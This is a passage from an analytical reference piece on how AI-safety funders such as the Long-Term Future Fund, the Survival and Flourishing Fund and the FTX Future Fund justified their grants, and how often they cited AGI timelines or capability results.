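The managers funded forecasting research in two grants from 2021. Anson Ho received $4,800 to study takeoff speed, and Gleave cited Ho's strong physics degree, his independent study of AI safety and the shallowness of earlier work on the question. Noemi Dreksler received about $99,550 to survey economists, the public and other groups about AI. Bergal hoped that a specialist could make surveys cheaper and supply data when other people needed it for decisions. The managers treated uncertainty about AI's future as a reason to fund research and did not say what answers they expected.

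Caleb Parikh gave a clearer reason based on AI progress when he explained a $10,840 grant for a workshop on whether current or near-term AI systems could be conscious. He found it "pretty worrying given the rapid pace of progress in ML" (machine learning) that so few people were studying the question. This is a claim about AI progress in general, and it depends less on when AGI arrives than on whether current or near-term systems might have interests of their own. In the same report, which covers January 2022 to April 2023, Matthew Gray gave several reasons for $195,000 in seed funding for Leap Laboratories, one of which was that trends in AI development suggested a need for interpretability methods that would work on any model.

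Thomas Larsen assessed a $167,480 grant for a team trying to detect dishonesty in AI systems by examining their internal activity. He expected the method to stop working if a developer trained a model against it, so it could reveal a problem but not fix it. He thought it might still help people argue for halting development before a company went on to AGI. His case assumes that in the last stage before AGI, developers will face obvious warning signs and be under pressure to continue, but it doesn't depend on when that happens.

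The risk that a grant would speed up AI progress could also count against it. In 2023 the fund gave two researchers $40,000 to write academic papers on their completed work steering language models, including GPT2-XL, an old OpenAI system. Zhang worried that better control over models would make them more useful commercially and so speed up AI development. He guessed that the managers were right to fund the papers anyway, but wrote that they often found such cases hard to judge.

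Results in safety research also affected the fund's policy. After advances in mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a neural network do), other organisations began hiring and funding more people in that field. The fund's managers then raised their standard for such grants, because others would now support the work.

### Why managers could leave timelines out

One manager said in a comment that they often compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost three times as much, they asked whether it would do more good than three such grants. Parikh's team used explicit calculations less often, and one manager guessed that 5–20% of evaluations included them.

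The fund had already accepted the cause, and a timeline estimate can also cancel out when a manager compares an application with break-even grants. If shorter timelines double the value of both, the manager will make the same choice as before.

This works only if the grants produce results at similar speeds. Suppose the same money could fund either a four-year PhD, followed by four units of useful research a year, or several short projects that produce 12 units within a year. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, the PhD produces 24 units before then, but if it arrives in three, the PhD produces none. A manager who gave each date a 50% chance would value the two options equally, so a small change in that probability would determine which one to fund.

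The fund paid for PhDs and master's degrees as well as three-month projects. When Gleave explained the $250,000 grant for Amon Elders's PhD, he discussed research skills, credentials and the risk that Elders would settle on an unhelpful topic. The skills and credentials are useful only if there are several years left to use them. Gleave may have considered this, or he may have treated a PhD as the normal way to enter research.

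His assessment of David Krueger's laboratory does mention time, but in connection with the supply of mentors. He thought experienced mentors might soon stop being scarce, which would make a new laboratory less influential. He still judged that the grant narrowly met the fund's standard, even counting only the effects he expected before then. Someone searching the reports for concern about the near future could easily mistake this for a prediction of short AI timelines.

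Gleave's thresholds of $50, $100 and $200 for an hour of research could also depend on an unstated timeline, since an hour of safety research this year is worth more if few years remain. He did not explain where the thresholds came from.

### Grants without a public explanation

By the time the report on late 2021 came out, applicants could decline a public report, and two of that round's grantees had done so. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked for no public report. The fund granted about $9.1 million in 12 of those 16 months alone, so these grantees received less than a sixth of the money granted over the whole period.

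From May 2023 to March 2024, 13 grantees, with $529,819, asked for the same. That is equivalent to about a tenth of the $5.36 million the fund paid out. Another 25, with $790,251, asked to be anonymous. Their grants still appear in the list with an amount and a purpose, such as $275,000 for a platform to study the workings of language models. (The 25 anonymous entries add up to about $1.01 million. The lower figure may leave out money that the fund had awarded but not yet paid.)

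A payout report can explain a grant without naming the grantee. Zhang wrote a fairly full explanation of a $17,000 grant to an unnamed biosecurity researcher, including his worry that he had relied too heavily on advisers. He also wrote that he had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. He thought they were originally meant to protect sensitive personal information or dangerous research, and suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity because having a public funder was a nuisance. Another manager told him they disagreed.

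Commenters objected when EA Funds, which ran this fund and several others, announced that public reports were optional. One called the lack of transparency problematic and asked for the reasons. Bergal replied that several people had avoided applying because they didn't want a public report. Some might fear for their job prospects or want help with their mental health without everyone knowing. She thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

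A potential donor then suggested publishing anonymous totals for each type of grant. The donor would be less willing to give if the fund was paying for people's mental health support, but would have no way to know if all such grants were private. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even the anonymous totals. Another commenter feared that donations would disappear into "mysterious black holes".

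EA Funds' new project lead answered that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that donors wouldn't be paying for work they couldn't see. But between January 2022 and April 2023, the managers referred only two grants elsewhere, while 52 grantees had no public report, so the fund apparently paid for most of the unreported grants itself. The project lead also said that EA Funds mainly suited donors happy to rely on its managers' judgement. A critic pointed out that Giving What We Can, a group that encourages charitable giving, was recommending the funds to "most people", few of whom could assess the managers. After FTX collapsed, other commenters asked whether EA Funds had reconsidered, but the managers did not reply on that page.

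The managers were more conflicted in a 2023 discussion. One noted that almost all grantees had ties to effective altruism or related communities, so secrecy hid those ties but didn't remove them. Another was willing to let donors restrict their gifts to public grants if enough donors cared. The managers also acknowledged that only a small minority of requests for privacy were due to dangerous information.

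The missing grants could make the published reasons less representative. Several anonymous entries from 2023 were for people about to join American think tanks or working on AI policy. People who want political careers have more reason to hide a link to the fund than people who publish interpretability research. If managers considered timing more often when funding policy work, the published reasons would understate how much timing mattered to them.

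### What the fund told its donors

The managers chose which grants to explain partly to help donors decide whether to give. Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were probably unrepresentative of the average grant, and certainly of what an extra donation would fund. For a picture of what an extra donation would fund, Zhang referred readers to a post about hypothetical applications the fund would narrowly reject.

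In its main messages to supporters from 2023 onwards, the fund doesn't talk more about short timelines when it asks for money, though a funder might be expected to because short timelines make a gift seem urgent.

| Message | Main points | What it included about AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Request for donations, summer 2023 | Reserves of about $1 million would cover roughly a month of grants; Open Philanthropy would add $2 for each $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million | Nothing about timelines |
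| Bergal's retrospective, 2023 | The fund had become slow and unreliable and needed more managers | Nothing about timelines |
| Closing announcement, August 2026 | Other funders now did similar work and the managers had other plans | Progress had been "very fast" |
| Launch of a successor, August 2026 | Much more money was coming and the field needed organisations able to use it | No date for transformative AI |

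The fund's 2023 appeal was about a shortage of money. The managers had raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available to the whole field. Under the new standard, they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. ChatGPT came out at about the same time, so the dates alone do not show why the fund became more selective.

Coefficient Giving used striking AI results in its 2025 appeal to new funders. The Long-Term Future Fund may have needed such results less, as many of its donors presumably already shared its view of AI. Its managers could also be discouraging. When commenters asked for assurance that the fund wouldn't support harmful work, several managers gave their own opinions, and Zhang summarised the result as being "unable to provide strong assurances".

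Donors also affected how much the managers wrote, since a fund that needs small donors has a practical reason to explain itself to them. At the end of 2021 the fund received $2.58 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.42 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Bergal expected it to depend mainly on large funders in future. In her retrospective, she said she had always cared more about making good grants than about informing the wider community. She still regretted that the fund hadn't published more, and expected reports to become more frequent as it raised more of its own money.

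That didn't last long. In about late 2024, Zhang wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund*, a progress update on the funding site Manifund, that the reports still went only to March 2024 and that he hoped to change this soon. The fund kept a public database of its grants. It closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

Parikh, the Long-Term Future Fund's last leader, almost certainly wrote its closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He mentioned the speed of AI progress when describing how much had changed since 2017, but his reasons for leaving had more to do with his work. He thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with technical research and with building organisations to develop deep views of their own. He and his colleagues also had projects they thought more valuable than evaluating applications.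 Some of the grants he most wanted to make, for example to companies or for work close to politics, carried legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he had begun to limit what he considered.

Parikh decided not to pass the fund's name to a new team because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. That fits the payout reports, in which managers often relied on their own impressions of applicants. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and other projects under the old managers' direction, and about $0.9 million to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

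EA Funds based its appeal for the new fund on an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving, and on an argument that the next 12 to 18 months would largely determine whether there were enough organisations to use the money. The new team plans to publish quarterly reports that explain a representative selection of grants and include private grants in the totals. It expects to publish the first before the end of 2026.

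## What did the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund publish about their reasons?

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers explained individual grants under their own names. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly publishes numbers. These show how much each group of its evaluators wanted to give each applicant, to the nearest thousand dollars, but not the evaluators' reasons. The FTX Future Fund published the probabilities behind its interest in AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change them.

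### How the S-process divides the money

The S stands for "simulation". In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's description, the Recommenders and the funder "simulate a large number of counterfactual delegation scenarios". In other words, the software shows how the grants would change if Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, trusted one Recommender more and another less. A round takes six to eight months and goes roughly like this:

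1. Applicants fill in a form that also requests a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that Tallinn's trusted "Speculators" can approve. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed consideration in the round.
2. Each Recommender gives an application a "marginal utility function", a curve for how much good each further dollar would do. The curve falls, because a charity presumably spends its first dollars on its best ideas.
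3. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders themselves, according to how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. The software allocates the money in small amounts. In 2021, simulated versions of the Recommenders took turns, each giving $1,000 at a time to whatever that person valued most at that point.
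6. Tallinn can adjust the results before he makes the grants.

A commenter on *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* suggested that a worked example would help people give feedback on the process. In this invented example, Anna and Ben each direct $30,000, in steps of $10,000. They are considering a research laboratory and a policy group. The numbers are the value each of them puts on a charity's next $10,000, whoever provides it.

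| | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Anna: policy group | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: policy group | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Anna goes first and gives $10,000 to the laboratory. Ben gives $10,000 to the policy group. They do the same on their second turns. Anna then gives her last $10,000 to the laboratory, which now has $30,000. Ben values the policy group's third $10,000 at 2 and the laboratory's fourth at 3, so he gives his last $10,000 to the laboratory. The laboratory ends up with $40,000 and the policy group with $20,000.

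If either Anna or Ben had directed the whole $60,000 alone, they would also have given $40,000 to the laboratory and $20,000 to the policy group, even though Anna thinks the laboratory has the best first use for the money and Ben thinks the policy group does. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell which of them had decided, or that they disagreed.

Their reasons are even harder to recover. Anna might favour the laboratory because she expects AGI within five years, while Ben might have no view on that and favour it because he trusts a friend who works there. The public table would show only "$40,000" and "General support".

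The final grants also may not show a Recommender's objections. If Ben thought the laboratory worthless, his last $10,000 would go to the policy group and each charity would get $30,000. The result would be the same if he thought it dangerous, because the 2021 curves didn't allow negative values. Ben could try to talk Anna out of funding it, but he couldn't use his own numbers to cancel her $30,000. The 2021 Recommenders originally had a veto that could keep a grant off the public list but not stop it. They unanimously gave it up, partly so that nobody would read an unused veto as an endorsement.

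The size of a request also matters. In 2021 each Recommender set a curve, a straight line by default, by choosing the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless and how sharply the curve bent in between. Suppose a Recommender thinks equally well of two charities, but one could use up to $400,000 and the other only $200,000. If the budget runs out when another dollar to either charity is worth half as much as the first dollar was, the first charity gets $200,000 and the second $100,000. One of that year's Recommenders advised applicants to ask for a lot of money. They regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a mathematics group, and blamed the default curves and the group's modest request.

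### Sums without a single reason

In recent rounds, the fund's software has also let a simulated evaluator direct some of the money. This "synthetic mean Recommender" uses the average of the human Recommenders' curves. In 2024 it recommended $97,000 for the Future Society, $70,000 for Pour Demain and $27,000 for History Lab, none of which got anything from the human Recommenders. This can happen when several Recommenders think fairly well of a charity but each would rather fund something else first. In 2025 the simulated Recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research organisation FAR AI.

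The fund also divides its human Recommenders into three tracks. Six serve on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, which is about preventing concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which is about using AI to empower the disempowered. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the 2025 Recommenders crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions became less meaningful, so a grant's track doesn't reliably indicate the kind of reason behind it. The Freedom Track's three Recommenders directed $13.99 million, when the fund had expected $2–4 million, while applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million.

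A large change in a grant can reveal little about the reasons for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was recommended for $54,000 in 2024 and $1,607,000 in 2025, with nearly all of the money in both years coming from the Freedom Track. Two of the track's three Recommenders, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served both times, so a new panel isn't the obvious explanation. The Recommenders might have become more worried about short timelines, which would fit MIRI's long record of warnings. They might also have liked MIRI's new plans or had more money to direct.

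The matching pledges that the fund introduced in 2025 also provide a mechanical explanation. Tallinn pays these only if other donors give too, and the software gave applicants who accepted them a boost to reflect the outside money they would attract. Matching pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 and about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended across the round.

The largest sum in the 2025 table was $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* forecast. The Main Track accounted for $1,530,000 of this, up from $71,000 in 2024. Metaculus, the forecasting site, was also recommended for $750,000. So Tallinn's fund spends a good deal on estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, though it doesn't cite any such estimate as a reason for its grants. The Recommenders may have shared the AI Futures Project's forecast, admired how much attention it got, or thought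 that someone should do this work whatever it concluded.

Outsiders have to work out even which cause a grant belongs to. JuanGarcia estimated AI's share of the 2025 round by sorting 89 organisations by cause after a brief look at their websites. This method shows what the organisations do, which may not be what attracted a Recommender.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff calculated who would have received money from a larger budget. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, would have received $780,000 of an extra $5 million, but only $950,000 of an extra $15 million. METR, which tests AI models, would have gone from $220,000 to $1,210,000. The Recommenders apparently saw a smaller but more urgent funding gap at SecureBio than at METR. Staff had to extrapolate Tallinn's trust in each Recommender for the last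 $10 million, which may explain some of the difference. Another donor could use these figures to decide where to give, but they don't show what either charity would do with the money.

### What one Recommender remembered of 2021

Recommenders can explain their reasoning if they want to, and one of the six who divided $9.6 million in 2021 published a long account of the experience. It suggests that the size of many grants depended less on forecasts about AI than on how easily a group could show it was competent, trustworthy and able to spend the money.

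By that account, a Recommender would typically ask which cause an application belonged to, whether the applicants would do what they proposed, and whether they had a track record. The Recommender would then ask whether the work could backfire, whether anything about the group felt uncomfortable, and how much it could spend. The list doesn't include when AGI might arrive. As at the Long-Term Future Fund, the Recommenders may have settled that question before they read the applications.

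Timelines did come up in an argument about whether progress is good. Some people think that scientific and economic progress is harmful if it brings AGI closer and leaves less time to prepare. The Recommenders agreed to treat science and growth as good, though somewhat less good because of this worry, except where a project would specifically speed up AGI. They were treating an earlier AGI date as a possible effect of a grant, which requires believing that sooner would be worse but doesn't require a numerical forecast.

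The account also mentions GPT-3, an AI system that a research group called Ought was using to build tools for researchers. The Recommender at first thought the tools would do harm, because GPT-3 could speed up the routine parts of producing papers but not the thinking, which is the hard part. It later emerged that Ought was also testing an approach to alignment in which people and AI systems break a big task into small pieces that someone can check. The Recommender then stopped objecting but wasn't excited enough to fund Ought. The account does not use GPT-3 as evidence that AGI was near.

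The Recommenders had too little time to investigate, so they relied on impressions they already had, and some applicants received six- or seven-figure sums after very little research. Groups known to effective altruists got the benefit of the doubt. Because the money was Tallinn's, the Recommenders were also unsure how far to follow their own judgement and how far to guess what he would want, so a published valuation can be partly a guess about his priorities.

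Money, however, was plentiful. If any one of the six had been given the whole budget, they would have returned a substantial part of it. An application mostly had to be better than nothing, so a large grant didn't necessarily mean anyone was very enthusiastic about it.

By 2025 this had changed. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million of grants in 2024. Tallinn has said that one experiment was meant to help applicants raise money from more sources, because the fund's money was becoming "ridiculously contested". A grant of the same size could then mean stronger support than in 2021, because a charity had to beat better competition to get it. Mowshowitz's 2025 guide to nonprofits acknowledged, though, that time was still short.

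### What Tallinn has said himself

Tallinn's interest in AI began long before ChatGPT was released. The organisers of EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, already described him as a long-standing funder of work on existential risk when they invited him to discuss how his thinking about AI had become more complex. The moderator, Nathan Labenz, later became one of his Recommenders. ChatGPT therefore can't be the reason Tallinn entered the field, though it may have influenced what he has funded since.

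He now influences each round before the software computes anything, because the Speculators who control early grants are supposed to weigh his published priorities along with the fund's mission and their own reasoning. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. An applicant whom no Speculator wants to support will therefore rarely reach the Recommenders, and the published table will not include that decision.

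He uses his yearly giving reports, published for 2020 through 2024, mainly to show whether he kept a pledge. In 2020 he pledged minimum amounts for the next five years. The minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and he gave $9 million more. If ether had fallen to $1,000, the minimum would have been $20 million, however fast AI had advanced. The formula doesn't explain why he gave the extra $9 million or how he chose which causes to fund.

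The 2024 S-process round accounts for at most about two-fifths of that year's $51 million, so the tables leave out most of what he gave.

In a comment on that report, someone asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his money "in light of your timelines". He replied that he didn't. His timelines were "quite uncertain", and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious to him what to spend it on. A reply to a comment may not be his considered view, but this is one of the few places where a major donor was asked directly how timelines affect his spending. His answer implies that shorter timelines alone wouldn't lead him to give more, because he would also need something worth funding. Coefficient Giving's staff have described a similar problem, but they have responded by trying to create new organisations.

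Another commenter asked why Tallinn, a European, gave so much of his money in the United States. He attributed it to the options available and some "path-dependency". When he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew anything about it, apart from a few people in Oxford, lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he found collaborators there. This may have shaped hundreds of decisions, though no grant table would list it as a reason.

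Even the total for a round can be hard to predict from what he says beforehand. In April 2025 he mentioned a pledge of at least $10 million for that year's round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications estimated $10–20 million. The recommendations came to $34.33 million. The fund's announcement notes that this exceeded the estimate but gives no reason.

### AI as a reason to fund other causes

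In its 2026 call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote more about its reasons than usual, mostly to explain why it was adding rounds for causes other than AI. It estimated $2–4 million for each of three themes and discussed each in relation to AI.

On animal welfare, its organisers argued that the moral standards people set now could influence the values of future AI systems, so how humans treat animals might affect how AI treats every sentient being. They wrote that this made the subject more urgent "as AI capabilities continue to advance". On climate change, they thought "rapidly advancing" AI might speed up the adoption of clean energy and also raise demand for power, with potentially much greater effects over the coming decades.

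The third theme, human self-enhancement, depends most on AI. The organisers feared that AI could replace the human species and hoped that people with enhanced intelligence could keep pace with it. In support, they cited the statement, signed by the heads of major AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

These claims about progress are general. None of them mentions a specific system or gives a date more precise than "the coming decades". Coefficient Giving wanted to put more money into AI safety because of rapid progress, whereas here the fund used it to help justify spending on animals and the climate. The fund's other reasons included a wish to support a wider range of organisations and its commitment to compassion for all sentient beings.

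The main round kept its Freedom and Fairness tracks and had an estimated $14–28 million to distribute. The fund expected to announce the main round's results in September and the themed rounds' results by the end of November.

### The FTX Future Fund's case for AI

On a page about its areas of interest, the FTX Future Fund said its staff thought AI was the development most likely to change humanity's course this century. They wrote that AI could "before too long" automate scientific discovery and push economic growth well over 10% a year. They hoped this would help end poverty and disease, but feared that people might lose control of AI systems with goals of their own, or that whoever had the best AI would seize enormous power.

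This is a cause-level reason with a timeline estimate in words. The staff supported it with economic research on automation and growth. They also listed problems AI was already causing, such as bias and lack of transparency, but did not name any system responsible.

The page is no more specific than Open Philanthropy's or Tallinn's public statements. The Future Fund stands out for the AI Worldview Prize, a competition it announced in September 2022. Its staff wrote that their interest in AI was "fundamentally dependent" on difficult judgement calls that other people had not examined closely enough. They suspected that at least one of three things was true: that the whole concern with AI was "a misguided sideshow", that they should focus on it even more, or that they were right to worry but were working on the wrong parts of the problem. The answer would change how they spent hundreds of millions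 of dollars.

### $500,000 for changing a probability

The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved one of three probabilities past a threshold named in advance.

| Claim | Stated probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
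| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The award for either of the first two rose to $1.5 million if the probability went below 3% or above 75%. The staff also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, and the same for a standard critique of their position. At least six entrants would win a prize, even if nobody changed the staff's minds.

Beckstead supplied the three probabilities himself. For the first, he relied on Joe Carlsmith's analysis of the risk from power-seeking AI, which he found convincing, though he thought its final figure was perhaps a bit low. For the dates, he assumed that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would fall gradually, roughly halving between 2022 and the end of the century.

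The figures fit that description well. For the total chance of AGI arriving by 2100 to reach 60%, the yearly chance has to start at about 1% and fall to about 0.5%. That gives a chance of just under 20% before 2043 and about 40% before 2070. Multiplying the 40% by his 15% gives a chance of roughly 6% that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe through loss of control.

Beckstead was unsure about the underlying assumptions, especially how much computing power AGI would need. His range ran from what a human brain uses to a few orders of magnitude less than all of evolution used. He said he stood by the overall shape more than by the assumptions that might produce it. The fund said its probabilities were odds at which its staff would be willing to bet on either side, not the output of detailed models with strong evidence behind them.

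The staff wanted good quantitative arguments to change their minds. They also thought a group of technical experts, even a small one, could be quite persuasive if it reached very different conclusions and explained them. They didn't name a benchmark or an ability that would change their probabilities. This is partly because they were running an essay contest, and an entrant could have based an argument on a new capability result.

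### Promises made in advance

A reason given after a decision can look much the same whether or not it influenced the decision. A funder takes more of a risk by naming a threshold beforehand, because outsiders can later compare what it does with what it said it would do.

A threshold also shows what would be different if the funder turned out to be wrong, which most published reasons do not. A grant page might cite the possibility of AGI within 20 years, but readers can't tell whether the funder would have paid half as much, or nothing, if that had seemed less likely. Beckstead's figures at least imply that the fund's thinking would have changed significantly if AGI by 2043 had come to seem half as probable.

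The thresholds also imply which changes in his forecast would not matter. His probability of AGI by 2043 could have gone from 20% to 12% or to 40% without passing one. So if the fund made more AI grants after its timelines shortened modestly, the change in forecast may not be the reason.

Offering $500,000 for a better answer made the commitment more credible, because people seldom offer that much on a question they don't care about. But the staff also wanted to run a bold test of prizes as a way of giving money away, and they might have offered less if they had only wanted to check their beliefs.

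They also judged the entries themselves, and could decide that no argument had been good enough. They knew this looked bad, because entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had already spent so much on AI would admit it had been a mistake. The fund therefore planned a separate panel of superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events), chosen by the company Good Judgment. The panel could award $200,000 or more for an entry that the fund had wrongly passed over for one of the largest prizes, but it could not make the fund change its probabilities.

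Another obstacle was that the staff didn't plan to read everything. They expected to hear about a winning argument because people they trusted had praised it. An excellent essay that nobody in their circle liked could have failed without anyone at the fund considering it. Critics of the field would probably have worried about this more than about the thresholds.

In the announcement, the fund also didn't say which grants would grow or shrink if it passed a threshold, only that its thinking would change significantly. A drop to 10% needn't have meant leaving AI, since Karnofsky had thought a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough to make it a priority for Open Philanthropy, though his term covered more kinds of AI than Beckstead's. A rise to 45% might have led the fund to spend faster or to abandon projects that take decades to pay off.

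The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and his colleagues or the fund's donors, who included Sam Bankman-Fried, may have relied on different ones. A threshold can also show that a decision depends on a belief without showing how someone came to hold it. Beckstead had long thought that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do, and the announcement doesn't show whether arguments, friends or temperament first led him to concern himself with AI.

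### No winners, then six

The contest was due to run until 23 December 2022, but FTX collapsed in November, and Beckstead added a note saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so if the fund had survived a few weeks longer, its reaction would have been a good test of how a funder with published probabilities responds to a surprising AI system.

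Open Philanthropy (2023) took over the idea on a smaller scale, offering $225,000 for essays on the same two main questions. One aim was to get people who had already started writing for the Future Fund to publish their work. It offered two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, accepted essays until the end of May 2023, and then published the six winning essays.

The new contest had no thresholds. An essay could win by changing a judge's probability, clarifying a concept, or showing what to study next. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether the essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on whether it clarified the underlying ideas. All six prizes would be awarded in any case, so the awards don't show that anyone's forecast changed or that Open Philanthropy changed its grants.

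The judges, a panel of anonymous Open Philanthropy employees, disagreed by as much as Beckstead thought would significantly alter his own fund's approach. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same as his two thresholds, though the definitions of AGI differed slightly. Their probabilities of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%, wider than his thresholds of 7% and 35%. Some judges worked on global health rather than AI, so the spread may have been narrower among the people who made AI grants. Still, Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety on a large scale while its staff disagreed this much about when AGI would come.

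## How often do the documents cite timelines, and how often capability results?

The funders' strategy documents cite timeline estimates more often than capability results, and their explanations of individual grants rarely cite either. Of ten strategy documents from three of the four funders, at least eight contain a timeline estimate and five contain a capability result. Of 22 grant explanations, two cite a timeline estimate as a reason and none cites a capability result. These figures come from a small count made for this reference, since no earlier count seems to exist.

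### The Donations List Website

The closest thing to an existing data set is the Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik created to track donations by foundations and individuals, mostly in the effective altruism and rationality communities. Rice described the site in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*, shortly before its planned launch at the end of 2019. Visitors could look up a donor's gifts, or see everything one donor had given to one recipient alongside a list of documents that mention both. Rice had used it to look for money that reached MIRI indirectly, through organisations and people that Open Philanthropy had funded.

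The site covers at least three of the funders discussed here. *Donations List Website (retroactive)* (2023), a Manifund proposal to pay Naik $2,500 for past work, describes a list of thousands of donations. Its examples of donors include Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, but not the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

In 2019 the site had no systematic record of why donors gave. Rice listed adding one as a possible improvement. The considerations he thought it might track began with whether to give now or later, and included how far to trust cost-effectiveness calculations and which population ethics to use. AI timelines weren't on the list, though they might affect a donor's choice between giving now and later. Donors' reasoning was scattered across blog posts, comments and articles, and the site had collected only a fraction of the relevant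 documents. Its creators may have added notes on reasons since then, but someone would still have to sort those notes into categories to count how often each reason appears.

Even choosing grants from the site for such a count would take some care. Naik and Rice assigned causes to donations in a somewhat ad hoc way, so the same cause could appear under several names, and they had no fixed schedule for updating donors' records.

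### What counts as a mention

The count treats each strategy document as one text and each grant explanation as a separate text. A text can be marked for several kinds of reason, but only once for each kind, no matter how often it repeats the reason.

- Timeline estimates count only if the author offers them as reasons. Predictions about narrower technology don't count, such as Open Philanthropy's remark in 2016 that self-driving cars could become widespread relatively soon.
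- Capability results count only as evidence of how capable or dangerous AI has become, not if they merely illustrate a technical problem, date an event or form part of the funded work.
- General progress claims need neither a date nor a named result.
- Quality of the recipient includes past work, competence and recommendations.
- Lack of other funding includes relying on too few funders.
- A text gives no grant-level reason if it contains only the grant's purpose, how the grant came about and the focus area it belongs to.

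A separate mark shows whether a document cites a capability result only to support a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive or how fast AI will improve.

A text can cite the same system for different purposes. Karnofsky cited AlphaGo's victories in 2016 as evidence of recent progress. Later in the same post, he mentioned that commentators had remarked on the creativity of its play, to answer the intuition that coming up with new ideas would be especially hard for machines. Both passages support his forecast, so the post gets one mark for a capability result.

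The categories here omit some important reasons, such as building the field. When GiveWell explained its 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, it said that the institute's programme was the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Staff wanted to help the new field develop, and they wanted the academics who took part to feel that applying had been worth their time. Field-building would probably have appeared often if it had been counted.

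### Ten strategy documents

The table covers ten of the strategy documents discussed so far. It records only whether each kind of evidence is present.

| Document | Timeline estimate | Capability result | Result only supports a forecast | General progress claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, investigation, August 2015 | Yes | Yes (chess programs) | Yes | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, post on timelines, May 2016 | Yes | Yes (ImageNet, AlphaGo and others) | Yes | Yes |
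| Open Philanthropy, case for the cause, May 2016 | Yes | No | n/a | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's changed views, September 2016 | Yes | No | n/a | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, call for proposals, 2025 | Yes | Yes (bar exam, GPQA) | Yes | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, appeal to other donors, October 2025 | Unclear | Yes (GPT-5, virology tasks) | No | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, chief executive's letter, March 2026 | Yes | Yes (Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and others) | Yes | Yes |
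| Coefficient Giving, strategy post, autumn 2026 | Yes | No | n/a | Yes |
| FTX Future Fund, areas of interest | Yes, in words | No | n/a | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, call for applications, 2026 | No | No | n/a | Yes |
| Total | 8 of 10, and 1 unclear | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The appeal to donors is the unclear case. It describes a "narrow window of opportunity", which may mean that advanced AI was close, or only that this was a good time to give.

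The documents make general claims about AI progress more often than they cite timelines or capability results. This may be because a funder can say that AI is advancing without defending a date or choosing a benchmark that will soon look outdated.

At least two of the ten documents, the second post of May 2016 and the 2025 appeal, cite a lack of other funding as a reason, though the table has no column for it. The recipient's quality seldom comes up, since most strategy documents aren't about a particular recipient.

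Four of the five documents that cite a capability result use it to support a forecast. The exception is the 2025 appeal, which cites GPT-5 and the virology tasks as evidence that AI systems were becoming dangerous. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that the risks it worried about did not apply to the AI systems of the time. AlphaGo could suggest that dangerous systems were on the way, but nobody was claiming that a Go program could cause a catastrophe. By 2025, staff could point to a model that its own developer had classed as a high biological and chemical risk. This is only one document, but capability results seem more likely to serve as direct evidence of danger as AI systems become more capable.

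### Twenty-two grant explanations

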